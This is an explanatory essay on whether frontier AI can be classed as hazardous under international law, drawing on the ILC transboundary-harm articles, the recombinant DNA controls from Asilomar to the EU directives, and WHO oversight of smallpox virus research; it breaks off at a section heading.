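# Biotechnology, geoengineering and pathogen research as precedents for classing AI as hazardous

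## What it means to class an activity as hazardous

In international law, classing an activity as hazardous means deciding that it carries enough risk to require special duties, such as getting a permit, writing a risk assessment or warning neighbouring states. The activity usually stays lawful, but anyone who wants to carry it out must first meet the duties that apply. Governments have classed several technologies this way that had done little proven harm, including genetically modified organisms, adding iron to the sea to make plankton grow, and research on some dangerous pathogens. Some lawyers and researchers now want governments to do the same with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI).

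There is no world office where a state can apply to have an activity classed as hazardous. The state can change its own law, which mostly applies to people and places under its jurisdiction. It can negotiate a treaty, or persuade the parties to an existing treaty to amend it. It can also argue that general international law already covers the activity without naming it. That argument usually starts from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

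### The general rule

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law, took up cross-border harm from lawful activities in 1978. It did so because the law of state responsibility dealt with wrongful acts, and a state can act lawfully and carefully and still injure its neighbour. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, traces concern about such harm to nuclear and space activities. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first jurist to lead the drafting, wanted rules that would regulate such activities "without recourse to prohibition", and the 2001 text follows that approach.

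Article 1 has four criteria. International law must not already prohibit the activity. The activity must take place on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control (a ship on the high seas is normally under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies). It must involve a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state, whether or not the two states share a border. Finally, the harm must come through the activity's physical consequences. The Commission added this last condition to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, but it is hard to apply to software.

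The third criterion leaves out harm to areas that belong to no state, such as the open ocean. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, noted in a resolution that the articles address harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control. Julio Barbosa, who led the drafting from 1985 to 1996, considered adding damage to areas beyond any state's jurisdiction or control, but according to Pemmaraju such damage did not readily fit the topic unless some state's people, property or resources were also harmed.

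### How much risk is enough

Article 2 considers both the probability and the magnitude of harm, covering activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. In a draft of the commentary dated 1 June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) called these "two poles" and placed the covered activities between them. An activity with a very low probability of significant but not disastrous harm is not covered.

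The Commission gave no figures or formula, so the table below uses invented ones. It multiplies the chance of harm by the damage, which is only the simplest way of combining them, and treats any activity with a result above $1 million a year as covered.

| Invented activity near a border | Chance of harm abroad per year | Damage abroad if it happens | Chance × damage | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
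| Smelter whose fumes reach foreign crops | 50% | $20 million | $10 million | Yes: high probability, significant harm |
| Chemical plant on a shared river | 2% | $500 million | $10 million | Yes: between the poles |
| Nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 | $200 billion | $20 million | Yes: low probability, disastrous harm |
| Fuel depot | 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | $2,000 | No: very low probability, merely significant harm |
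| Refinery with a faint smell | 90% | $10,000 | $9,000 | No: detectable, but not significant |

The reactor and the depot have the same chance of an accident and differ only in the size of the worst case, so the reactor's operator cannot escape the rules just by showing that an accident is unlikely. But calculating the expected loss requires a probability, and people may disagree widely about the probability of an accident with a new technology. If one expert puts the reactor's chance at one in a million and another at one in a hundred, the expected loss is $200,000 by the first estimate and $2 billion by the second, and only the second expert would class the reactor as hazardous.

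The term "significant" is itself imprecise. The International Law Commission took it to mean more than "detectable" but less than "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, industry or agriculture. The Commission also accepted that the word involves a value judgment, which may change as people come to value a resource more. In the 2019 debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, several delegations were dissatisfied that the articles do not define significant transboundary harm.

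Whether an activity counts as risky depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time, not on the operator's own estimate. An operator who underestimated the danger, or was unaware of it, was still running a risky activity if such an observer would have seen the risk. If harm occurs that no informed observer could have foreseen, the activity did not involve a "risk" in this sense, however bad the outcome.

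Whether an activity counts as hazardous can change while it is under way. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. New scientific knowledge can have the same effect by revealing a weakness that was there from the start. States therefore have a continuing duty to look for activities that carry such a risk, beyond those they already recognize. This duty may be the most demanding part of the articles for a fast-moving technology, since a government that never looks is already failing to meet it.

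### What the state must then do

For the chemical plant in the table, article 6 says the government must require the company to get permission before it starts, and again before any major change. Plants already running need permission too, though the government may let them operate while they apply. Under article 7, the government must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Companies normally carry out the assessment themselves, following official guidelines, and an authority that the government designates then evaluates it.

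If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the state downstream, send it the technical information, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. Either state can ask for consultations, and both must conduct them in good faith. The downstream state cannot veto the plant. If the talks fail, the government may still approve it, provided that it takes its neighbour's interests into account. The Commission deliberately withheld a veto because these activities are lawful and often important to the economy of the state that hosts them.

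A duty of due diligence underlies all of these steps. It requires a state to make a proper effort, but not to guarantee the result. A state has met its obligation if it regulated, assessed and monitored the plant as a good government would, even if the plant later poisons the river. The required effort increases with the danger of the activity.

The articles are not a treaty, though the Commission recommended in 2001 that states consider making one. States have put off the decision ever since. In the 2019 debate, some delegations preferred to treat the articles as non-binding guidance or as a statement of customary law (the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice), while others thought a convention could be useful. The draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) commended the articles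 to governments "once again", left the question of a convention open, and put it on the agenda of the session that begins in 2027.

Customary law gives part of the Commission's articles more force. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the prevention of significant environmental harm as a customary duty. The Court held that the duty can arise before any harm has occurred, that the probability and severity of harm are assessed together, and that due diligence may require impact assessment, notification and consultation. The opinion concerns the environment, while the Commission's articles also protect people and property as such. A state would therefore be stretching the opinion if it relied on it for a danger that does not affect the environment.

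### Drawing the line, and the duties that can follow

The Commission used a general criterion, so its articles cover any activity that carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. It refused to attach a list of activities, mainly because it expected new technology to make any list outdated. Many treaties use the list approach instead, naming the covered activities, substances or organisms one by one, usually in an annex. The list in the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, for instance, includes crude oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel. With a permitted list, the rule forbids a whole category, such as all dumping at sea, except for the items on the list.

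The choice matters most for new technologies. Under a list of hazardous activities, a new technology is unrestricted until the parties agree to add it. Under a list of permitted activities, a new technology that falls within the banned category is forbidden until the parties agree to allow it. A general criterion may cover a new technology from the start, but somebody has to judge whether it meets the criterion, and the government best placed to judge often hopes to profit from the technology. Lawmakers can also combine these approaches, and states may write a list into their own law to carry out the Commission's general rule.

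Classing an activity as hazardous can impose duties of varying strictness, and the definition of "hazardous" does not determine which ones apply. The mildest duty is to assess the risk and record the result. A duty to notify adds a warning to others, who can then object. A consent requirement goes further by letting another state refuse. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, an importing country decides whether to accept an organism before its first shipment for release into the environment. A prohibition with exceptions is stricter still, making the activity unlawful unless it fits an exemption or has a special permit.

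Calling an activity hazardous does not automatically impose strict liability, a duty to pay for damage without proof of fault. Strict liability also does not stop anybody from going ahead with the activity. Pemmaraju describes how Barbosa at first wanted states themselves to be strictly liable, but others objected that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed strict liability for the operator, with the state liable only if it failed in its own due diligence. The drafters had by then decided to finish the work on prevention first, and the Commission dealt with the allocation of loss in a separate set of principles in 2006. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI causes harm across borders while the rules on compensation remain territorial.

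### The precautionary approach

The precautionary approach addresses disagreements like the one between the two experts who differed about the reactor by a factor of ten thousand. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

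The idea was then quite new. The International Law Commission traced its first affirmation to a declaration that European governments adopted in Bergen in 1990, and described it as "a very general rule of conduct of prudence". Treaties soon adopted it. The objective of the Cartagena Protocol, for example, refers to Principle 15, as the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity explains in its training material.

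The precautionary approach lowers the amount of proof a government needs to act, but the potential harm must still be serious or irreversible. Governments also still need some evidence of risk. The International Court of Justice adopted an earlier tribunal's formula that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Precautionary measures must be cost-effective, and can range from an assessment requirement to an outright ban. States apply the approach according to their capabilities.

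### Why the question arises for AI

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, using thousands of linked chips. The model predicts what comes next in text and other data, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. This repeats across trillions of words and word fragments. Later adjustments favour useful answers and completed tasks. The whole process often takes months. A frontier run is meant to produce one of the most capable models of its time.

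Apart from its heavy use of electricity, an AI training run harms nobody. People fear what the model might do afterwards, or what someone might do with it. Engineers can forecast fairly well how much a larger run will reduce the model's prediction error, but they are much less able to forecast what the model will be able to do. They have to test the finished model to find out, and by then it is a file that somebody can copy or steal.

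In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from AI experts' warnings that AI development could end in human extinction. They concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, and that most of those who give the warning do not call it high. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that informed people are worried, but it does not supply a probability for the table, because the researchers had no past cases to count. If they are right about the magnitude, a frontier training run may belong near the reactor's end of the scale, though its probability of harm is even less certain than the reactor's.

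Druzin and colleagues argue from this that states already have an obligation to regulate. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life in human rights law. This step is open to dispute because lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and because both the Rio wording and the Court's opinion concern the environment. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate without settling which AI activities count as hazardous. Governments would still have to choose a trigger, such as an amount of computation, a test result or a judged level of risk, and decide what a developer who meets it must do.

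## 1973 to 1990: genetic engineering comes under national rules

In 1972 biologists reported a way to join DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from two different species. They could put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied the molecule every time the cell divided. Talbot explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign DNA was usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own. The researchers who used the technique began to ask for restrictions even though it had harmed nobody.

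### The scientists' pause

In June 1973 a majority of the scientists at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, voted to raise their concern with the US National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the meeting, warned in the resulting letter that biologists might eventually create viruses with unpredictable effects. They asked for a committee to study the problem and propose guidelines if it thought them necessary.

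The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. Some of its members, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had made recombinant DNA themselves. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) called on scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

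They worried mainly about the host. Biologists usually grew recombinant DNA in *Escherichia coli*. Strains of this bacterium live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene might spread beyond the laboratory. The committee admitted that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most of the country's public biomedical research. The pause had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

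### Asilomar's four levels

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The table shows the four containment levels described in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

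| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Air pressure kept below that outside, gloves, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
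| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The scheme sorted experiments by the source of the DNA and what it might do. Mammal DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. People could use the scheme without estimating the probability of an accident. Berg and colleagues conceded that the first risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

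The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case the physical one failed. Participants realized at the meeting that they could breed strains that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They still thought some work, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes, was too dangerous for any available containment.

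### The NIH guidelines

When NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, it made the conditions stricter than those agreed at Asilomar. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, listed six kinds of work that researchers were not to do for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from certain cancer viruses
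- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- engineering plant pathogens in ways likely to make them more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment
- growing more than 10 litres of organisms known to make harmful products, unless the NIH advisory committee made an exception.

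Every permitted experiment had two ratings, one for physical containment and one for biological containment. The physical scale ran from P1, equivalent to a hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological scale for *E. coli* ran from EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain K-12, to EK3, a weakened strain that researchers had tested in animals to confirm that it survived poorly. NIH had to certify each weakened strain before researchers could use it to meet the higher ratings. A biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work.

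The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and those it funded, and other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grantees. The maximum penalty was the loss of federal money, as the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* points out. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, though most complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but disagreed about their contents, and none reached the floor of either chamber. A few states and cities made the guidelines compulsory.

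NIH began to relax the rules within three years. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted those it considered least hazardous and allowed exceptions to the prohibitions. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80% of studies used K-12. NIH exempted research with K-12 in July 1981, five years after requiring strict containment for it. About ten years after Asilomar, nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt.

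NIH could move this quickly because it needed no vote in Congress. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal for comment at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and an NIH official then decided. After 1978, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to call the pause in 1974, proposed that the guidelines become a voluntary code. The committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

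### When the organisms went outdoors

Containment could not guide decisions about organisms meant to live in a field. NIH kept its general prohibition on outdoor release in 1978 but let its director grant exceptions. According to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, NIH then approved field tests of maize from Stanford and of tomato and tobacco plants from Cornell University, though neither went ahead. It also approved a request from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to test bacteria from which they had removed the genetic information that promotes frost on plants.

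In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, sued NIH for failing to properly examine the environmental effects of these releases. A federal judge blocked the bacteria test and barred NIH from approving any more releases. In 1985 an appeals court ruled that NIH did not have to write a full environmental impact statement for its whole programme, but it kept the bacteria test on hold until NIH had completed a shorter assessment.

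In June 1986, the US government published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws to regulate genetically engineered organisms. It divided the work among agencies, largely according to whether a product was a food, a drug or a pesticide. That year, the council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, drew on a report by its experts to declare that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms. It still recommended an independent, case-by-case review of their risks before any use outdoors, but said governments could exclude whole classes of organisms from official review.

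European governments went against this trend, as biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide* recounts. On 23 April 1990 the Council of the European Communities, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted two directives that governments had to write into national law by October 1991. The *Council Directive of 23 April 1990 on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms*, or Directive 90/219, covers work with microbes behind barriers. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* covers the release of modified organisms outdoors, including field trials and sales. The ministers said the release rules were needed mainly because living organisms could reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects, and because differences between national laws could hinder trade.

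Whether these rules apply depends on the technique used. An organism counts as genetically modified if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. One annex names techniques that qualify, such as recombinant DNA, and another exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then select the plants they want.

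### One crop under both approaches

Suppose two companies in 1992 each develop oilseed rape that survives the same weedkiller. One treats seeds with a chemical and finds a mutant with an altered enzyme. The other inserts a gene for the same altered enzyme. If the trait spreads from either company's crop to its wild relatives, farmers will face weeds that the weedkiller no longer kills.

Under Directive 90/220, a company with a mutant crop did not have to notify anyone, but a company that inserted a gene into a crop had to send its national authority a technical dossier and a risk evaluation before planting a trial. The authority had 90 days to decide, and the company could not plant without written consent. To sell the seed, the company had to submit a second notification, which its national authority again had 90 days to examine. If the authority approved, other member states had 60 days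 to object. One trial and one application to sell could thus take 240 days of official time, even if nobody asked for more information or objected.

Under a trigger based only on the plant's traits, regulators would review both companies' plants or neither, depending on whether they worried about resistant weeds. US practice was less consistent. The National Academies' history lists the extent of the genetic manipulation as a possible trigger, along with the product's intended use and the involvement of a plant or animal pathogen. Breeders often used DNA from a bacterium that causes plant tumours to carry new genes into plants, so even in the United States the company that inserted the gene could face a review that its competitor did not.

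The argument for regulating crops by their traits is that a trait such as weedkiller tolerance causes the problem, so the breeding method is a poor guide to the danger. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences found no evidence that recombinant DNA organisms posed unique hazards in the environment, and recommended that regulators judge an organism by its properties. But someone then has to decide which properties matter, and applying those criteria consistently could extend regulation to crops that farmers have grown safely for decades.

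A technique is much easier to identify, because a breeder knows whether she has inserted a gene long before anyone knows how the plant will behave in a field. The Council defended its exemptions by arguing that some older techniques had a long safety record, an idea already in the European Commission's 1988 proposal, according to Inf'OGM (2018). That is a reasonable argument for being more careful with a new method, but it does little to justify treating the two rape plants differently, since they carry the same trait. The negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol later also chose a trigger based on technique.

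### Was Asilomar a success?

Ten years after the meeting, Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that many people outside science admired it as an act of statesmanship, while many scientists thought they had overreacted to imaginary risks. Rich estimated that researchers had by then done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without anyone falling ill.

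That record alone cannot show whether the precautions were unnecessary or had worked. The relaxation of the rules is better evidence, because researchers kept working safely with K-12 after NIH removed most of the controls. The original fears were probably exaggerated, at least for that strain. The record is less informative about the most dangerous pathogens, which researchers could not use as freely. Asilomar's defenders can also reply that the scientists expected some of the hazards to prove overstated and asked for rules that could change.

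Another criticism is that scientists settled a public question among themselves. The Asilomar participants included a few lawyers, and journalists attended, but NIH's first advisory committee consisted of 14 scientists. The committee itself suggested adding two lay members in 1976. From 1978 at least six of its 25 members had to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and each local committee needed two members from outside the institution. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1976 by halting the higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied it. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.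 This suggests that lay people might not have chosen very different rules, though the board was reviewing a scheme that scientists had already designed.

The charge that Asilomar neglected ecology is only partly fair. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and wanted research on this before any large-scale use. But molecular biologists acknowledged that they rarely did such research, and NIH was still short of ecological expertise when requests for field tests arrived. William Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, expected outdoor release to be a much harder problem because it would involve dozens of organisms in dozens of settings, whereas Asilomar had dealt with practically one organism. In 1988 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, judged that a release was unlikely to disrupt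 an ecosystem but that the damage could be extremely severe if it did. This resembles one end of the range of risks that the International Law Commission later defined, a low probability of disastrous harm.

The critics have a stronger case on misuse. Berg and colleagues discussed accidents in 1974 and 1975 but not deliberate harm. NIH did list possible misuse as an issue in a draft environmental impact statement in 1976. In June 1982 its advisory committee voted against prohibiting the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Johnson reports that the committee thought the 1972 convention against such weapons already covered the work. But the convention gives biologists little guidance about peaceful research whose results could help someone else make a weapon. US officials took up that problem decades later in funding rules for work on dangerous pathogens.

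## 1979 to 2026: smallpox virus research needs WHO approval

The NIH guidelines applied in one country and mainly to scientists with federal funding. International rules govern research on live variola virus, which causes smallpox. Only two laboratories may do this research, and they first need permission from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Requiring international approval in advance is rare. One of the jurists who led the drafting of the International Law Commission's articles called it unthinkable for hazardous activities in general.

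The harm that variola could do was known from experience, unlike the harm people had feared from recombinant DNA. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century alone (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Governments disagreed about how likely the virus was to escape from storage and about whether research on it was worth that risk.

### Two laboratories

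The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the last known infection came from a laboratory in Britain a year later. When WHO's experts certified the eradication in December 1979, the remaining danger therefore came mostly from laboratory stocks of the virus. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, declared smallpox eradicated and endorsed the experts' recommendation that only a few sites should keep the virus.

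By the mid-1980s, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), all known stocks of the smallpox virus were in two laboratories that collaborated with WHO, one in the United States and one in Russia, then part of the Soviet Union. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta now holds the American stock, and VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia, holds the Russian one.

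### The destruction date

A WHO committee recommended in 1986 that the two laboratories destroy their stocks as well. Its successor proposed doing so on 31 December 1993, but that date passed after scientists objected. The committee then proposed 30 June 1995, which also passed after WHO's Executive Board put off discussing the issue. The Assembly then took up the question itself.

| Year | Resolution | What it changed |
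|---|---|---|
| 1980 | WHA33.3 and WHA33.4 | Declared smallpox eradicated and endorsed limiting the virus to a few sites |
| 1996 | WHA49.10 | Recommended destruction on 30 June 1999, if the Assembly confirmed it in a further decision |
| 1999 | WHA52.10 | Postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, to allow essential research under expert review |
| 2002 | WHA55.15 | Let the laboratories keep the virus with no fixed end date, for research with a definite purpose and a time limit |
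| 2007 | WHA60.1 | Ordered a major review of the research in 2010 and required inspections every two years, with published reports |

Before the 1999 deadline, WHO surveyed its 191 member states about destroying the virus. Only 79 answered, of which 74 favoured destruction, one was opposed and four were undecided. WHO's expert committee was more divided when it met in January 1999. Five members wanted the laboratories to destroy the virus by June, two wanted destruction eventually, with a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus in case it proved useful to science. The World Health Assembly postponed destruction that May. The research was still unfinished three years later, when the Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorized a "further, temporary, retention".

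Most members did not reply to the survey, so its majority was less impressive than it looks. Even a larger majority might have failed, because the Assembly wanted consensus and only the United States and Russia could destroy the stocks. According to Asher, a 2010 review for WHO concluded that the virus served no essential public health purpose. The next year the United States and Russia still wanted to keep it and proposed waiting five years before discussing a date for destroying it, while many other countries wanted it gone as soon as possible. Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011) reported that the Assembly postponed the matter for three years after two days of dispute. The Assembly did reaffirm that the laboratories should destroy the virus one day.

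### How a study gets approved

The 1999 resolution had WHO convene experts to review research proposals and report to the Assembly every year, according to the US government's *Notification of an Expansion to the Cooperative Agreement Award*. These experts form the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research.

A drug company that wants to test a treatment on live variola has to work with CDC or VECTOR because it cannot order a sample itself. CDC or VECTOR then presents a research proposal to the committee. BioFactura planned to work with CDC in this way for an antibody treatment in 2021.

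Committee members consider the study's safety and scientific merit, and whether it needs live virus at all. At the November 2021 meeting, they urged both laboratories to use related viruses or other substitutes wherever possible (WHO, 2022). By then, the committee had formally advised twice that researchers no longer needed live variola to develop vaccines or diagnostic tests. Each laboratory has a permanent representative on the committee, who knows the virus better than almost anyone but also has an interest in the research continuing.

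The committee advises on research proposals, and WHO's Secretariat (the permanent staff under the Director-General) decides whether to approve them. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the committee assessed ten ongoing projects in 2018 and the Secretariat approved them all. The committee reviews the proposals again each year.

Disputed proposals can take longer. WHO reported that in 2003 the committee wanted two other WHO expert groups to examine several safety questions before anyone recommended approval. According to *Protest against the development of GM smallpox to the World Health Organisation*, a 2005 press story copied by the campaign group GMWatch, Director-General Lee Jong-wook rejected one of the committee's recommendations and sent four others to the Assembly for a final decision.

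*Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016), by another campaign group, Third World Network, reports that the committee also rejected three proposals from US scientists outright in 2014 and 2015. This is good evidence that the review is more than a formality. But the committee's published report did not describe the three projects, so outsiders could not judge whether it was right to reject them.

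WHO's recommendations, revised in 2016, also limit work with the virus's DNA. No laboratory except CDC and VECTOR may hold more than 20% of the variola genome. The committee oversees the distribution of DNA to other researchers. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce live virus from DNA. WHO therefore regulates live variola by name and regulates possession of its DNA partly by quantity.

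International teams led by WHO inspect the two laboratories. In 1999 WHO's experts proposed a visit at least every five years, and the 2007 resolution set the interval at two years. According to the South-North Development Monitor, Thailand argued during the negotiations that WHO should publish the inspectors' reports in full, while the United States wanted to remove sensitive passages first. The inspectors use a European standard that covers 16 elements of laboratory safety and security.

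WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections between 2009 and 2026, not all of them on time. WHO inspected VECTOR in February 2019 and not again until October 2023, although it had planned an inspection for December 2021 after the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted its schedule.

### Why the laboratories still have the virus

In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The latest committee meeting the page lists is the 26th, held in Geneva on 13 and 14 November 2024. The two laboratories have no deadline for destroying their stocks.

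The reasons for keeping the virus have changed. In 2019 the main one was the need for at least two antiviral drugs against smallpox. Regulators had approved two by November 2021, and the committee noted that the research programme was meeting its objectives. Participants then pointed out that the virus might become resistant to the drugs, or that some patients might be unable to take them. Before the 2024 decision, WHO told its Executive Board that the committee still considered live virus essential and did not expect further antivirals to be developed quickly.

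These are reasonable medical arguments, and doctors have used antivirals from the programme against mpox, a related disease. But it is hard to say what result would now be enough to end the research. Supporters of destroying the remaining virus argue that scientists already have its full genome sequence and that manufacturers can make vaccines without it. Defenders of the research reply that someone else may have kept samples.

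There is some evidence that variola exists outside the declared stocks. In June 2014 workers at a US facility in Maryland found 16 vials from the 1950s, six of which contained live variola. No inspector had known to look for them. CDC analysed them before they were destroyed in front of WHO witnesses. *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) also cites a US intelligence assessment that Russia is probably hiding some of the virus for military use. WHO's inspectors visit the declared stock, so a clean report on VECTOR cannot rule out a hidden one.

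### Why governments accepted the controls

WHO has kept its role for four decades under unusually favourable conditions. The rules for live virus cover one agent, which a specialist laboratory can identify, so nobody has to decide whether a particular study is risky enough to need approval. There are only two declared holders, so one inspection team can visit both.

WHO also had an advantage over any new agency, which would have had to earn access to the laboratories. WHO had run the eradication campaign, which the United States and the Soviet Union had together pressed it to strengthen in 1966, and it had working relations with both laboratories before it began to approve their research.

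Most other countries lost little by giving up the virus, because the disease was gone and manufacturers make smallpox vaccine from vaccinia, a different virus. South Africa even had its cloned fragments of variola DNA destroyed in January 2014, with WHO staff watching. No company sold variola or needed it for a product, whereas seed companies had a great deal to gain from modified crops. Influenza, the subject of a later dispute over risky experiments, would be much harder to confine to two sites, because laboratories around the world use it to track outbreaks and prepare vaccines.

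### Resolutions are weaker than a treaty

The Assembly's resolutions on variola are recommendations and do not bind states as a treaty would. WHO wants its members to write the rules on variola DNA into their own laws or biosafety guidelines, but cannot make them do so. The Assembly can adopt binding regulations on some health matters, as it did with the International Health Regulations on the international spread of disease, but it has not done so for the variola stocks.

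The arrangement therefore depends heavily on two governments continuing to cooperate, and one of them, the United States, has left WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced the departure on 22 January 2026. Health experts had warned a year earlier that it could end WHO's oversight of the CDC laboratory in Atlanta and leave the United States without its means of scrutinizing the Russian laboratory. David Evans, a virologist who had twice inspected the CDC laboratory, thought leaving might not make a leak more likely, but he valued the inspections because they reduced suspicion of illicit work.

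The inspections have so far continued even though the United States has left WHO. A WHO team visited the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, though it asked for a plan to deal with its other findings (WHO, 2026). This is encouraging, but the US government would find it harder to obey WHO if it rejected a study the government badly wanted than to admit inspectors.

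### Horsepox was outside the rules

WHO's approval procedure covered variola, the smallpox virus, but not its relatives. In March 2017 the biotech company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had made one of these, horsepox virus, as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) describes this as the first synthesis of an orthopoxvirus, the group that includes variola. The scientist's team had made the virus from ordered DNA, and a journal published the work in January 2018. WHO's advisory committee had heard about the project in 2016, but the team did not need WHO's permission.

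WHO's advisers had already concluded in 2015 that destroying the two stocks would no longer be irrevocable, because someone might recreate the virus. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) notes that recreating variola would break the Assembly's rules, but that anyone who tried "may not know or care about WHO’s rules". Control over the two stocks gives WHO no power over such people. Restraining them would take national laws that apply to every laboratory and to the companies that supply DNA.

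WHO could have covered horsepox by extending its approval procedure to all orthopoxviruses. Scientists would then have needed the same approval to work with vaccinia, which manufacturers need for smallpox vaccine, and with the safer related viruses that the committee wants them to use in place of variola.

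## 1989 to 2001: the Lugano Convention and the UN list that was dropped

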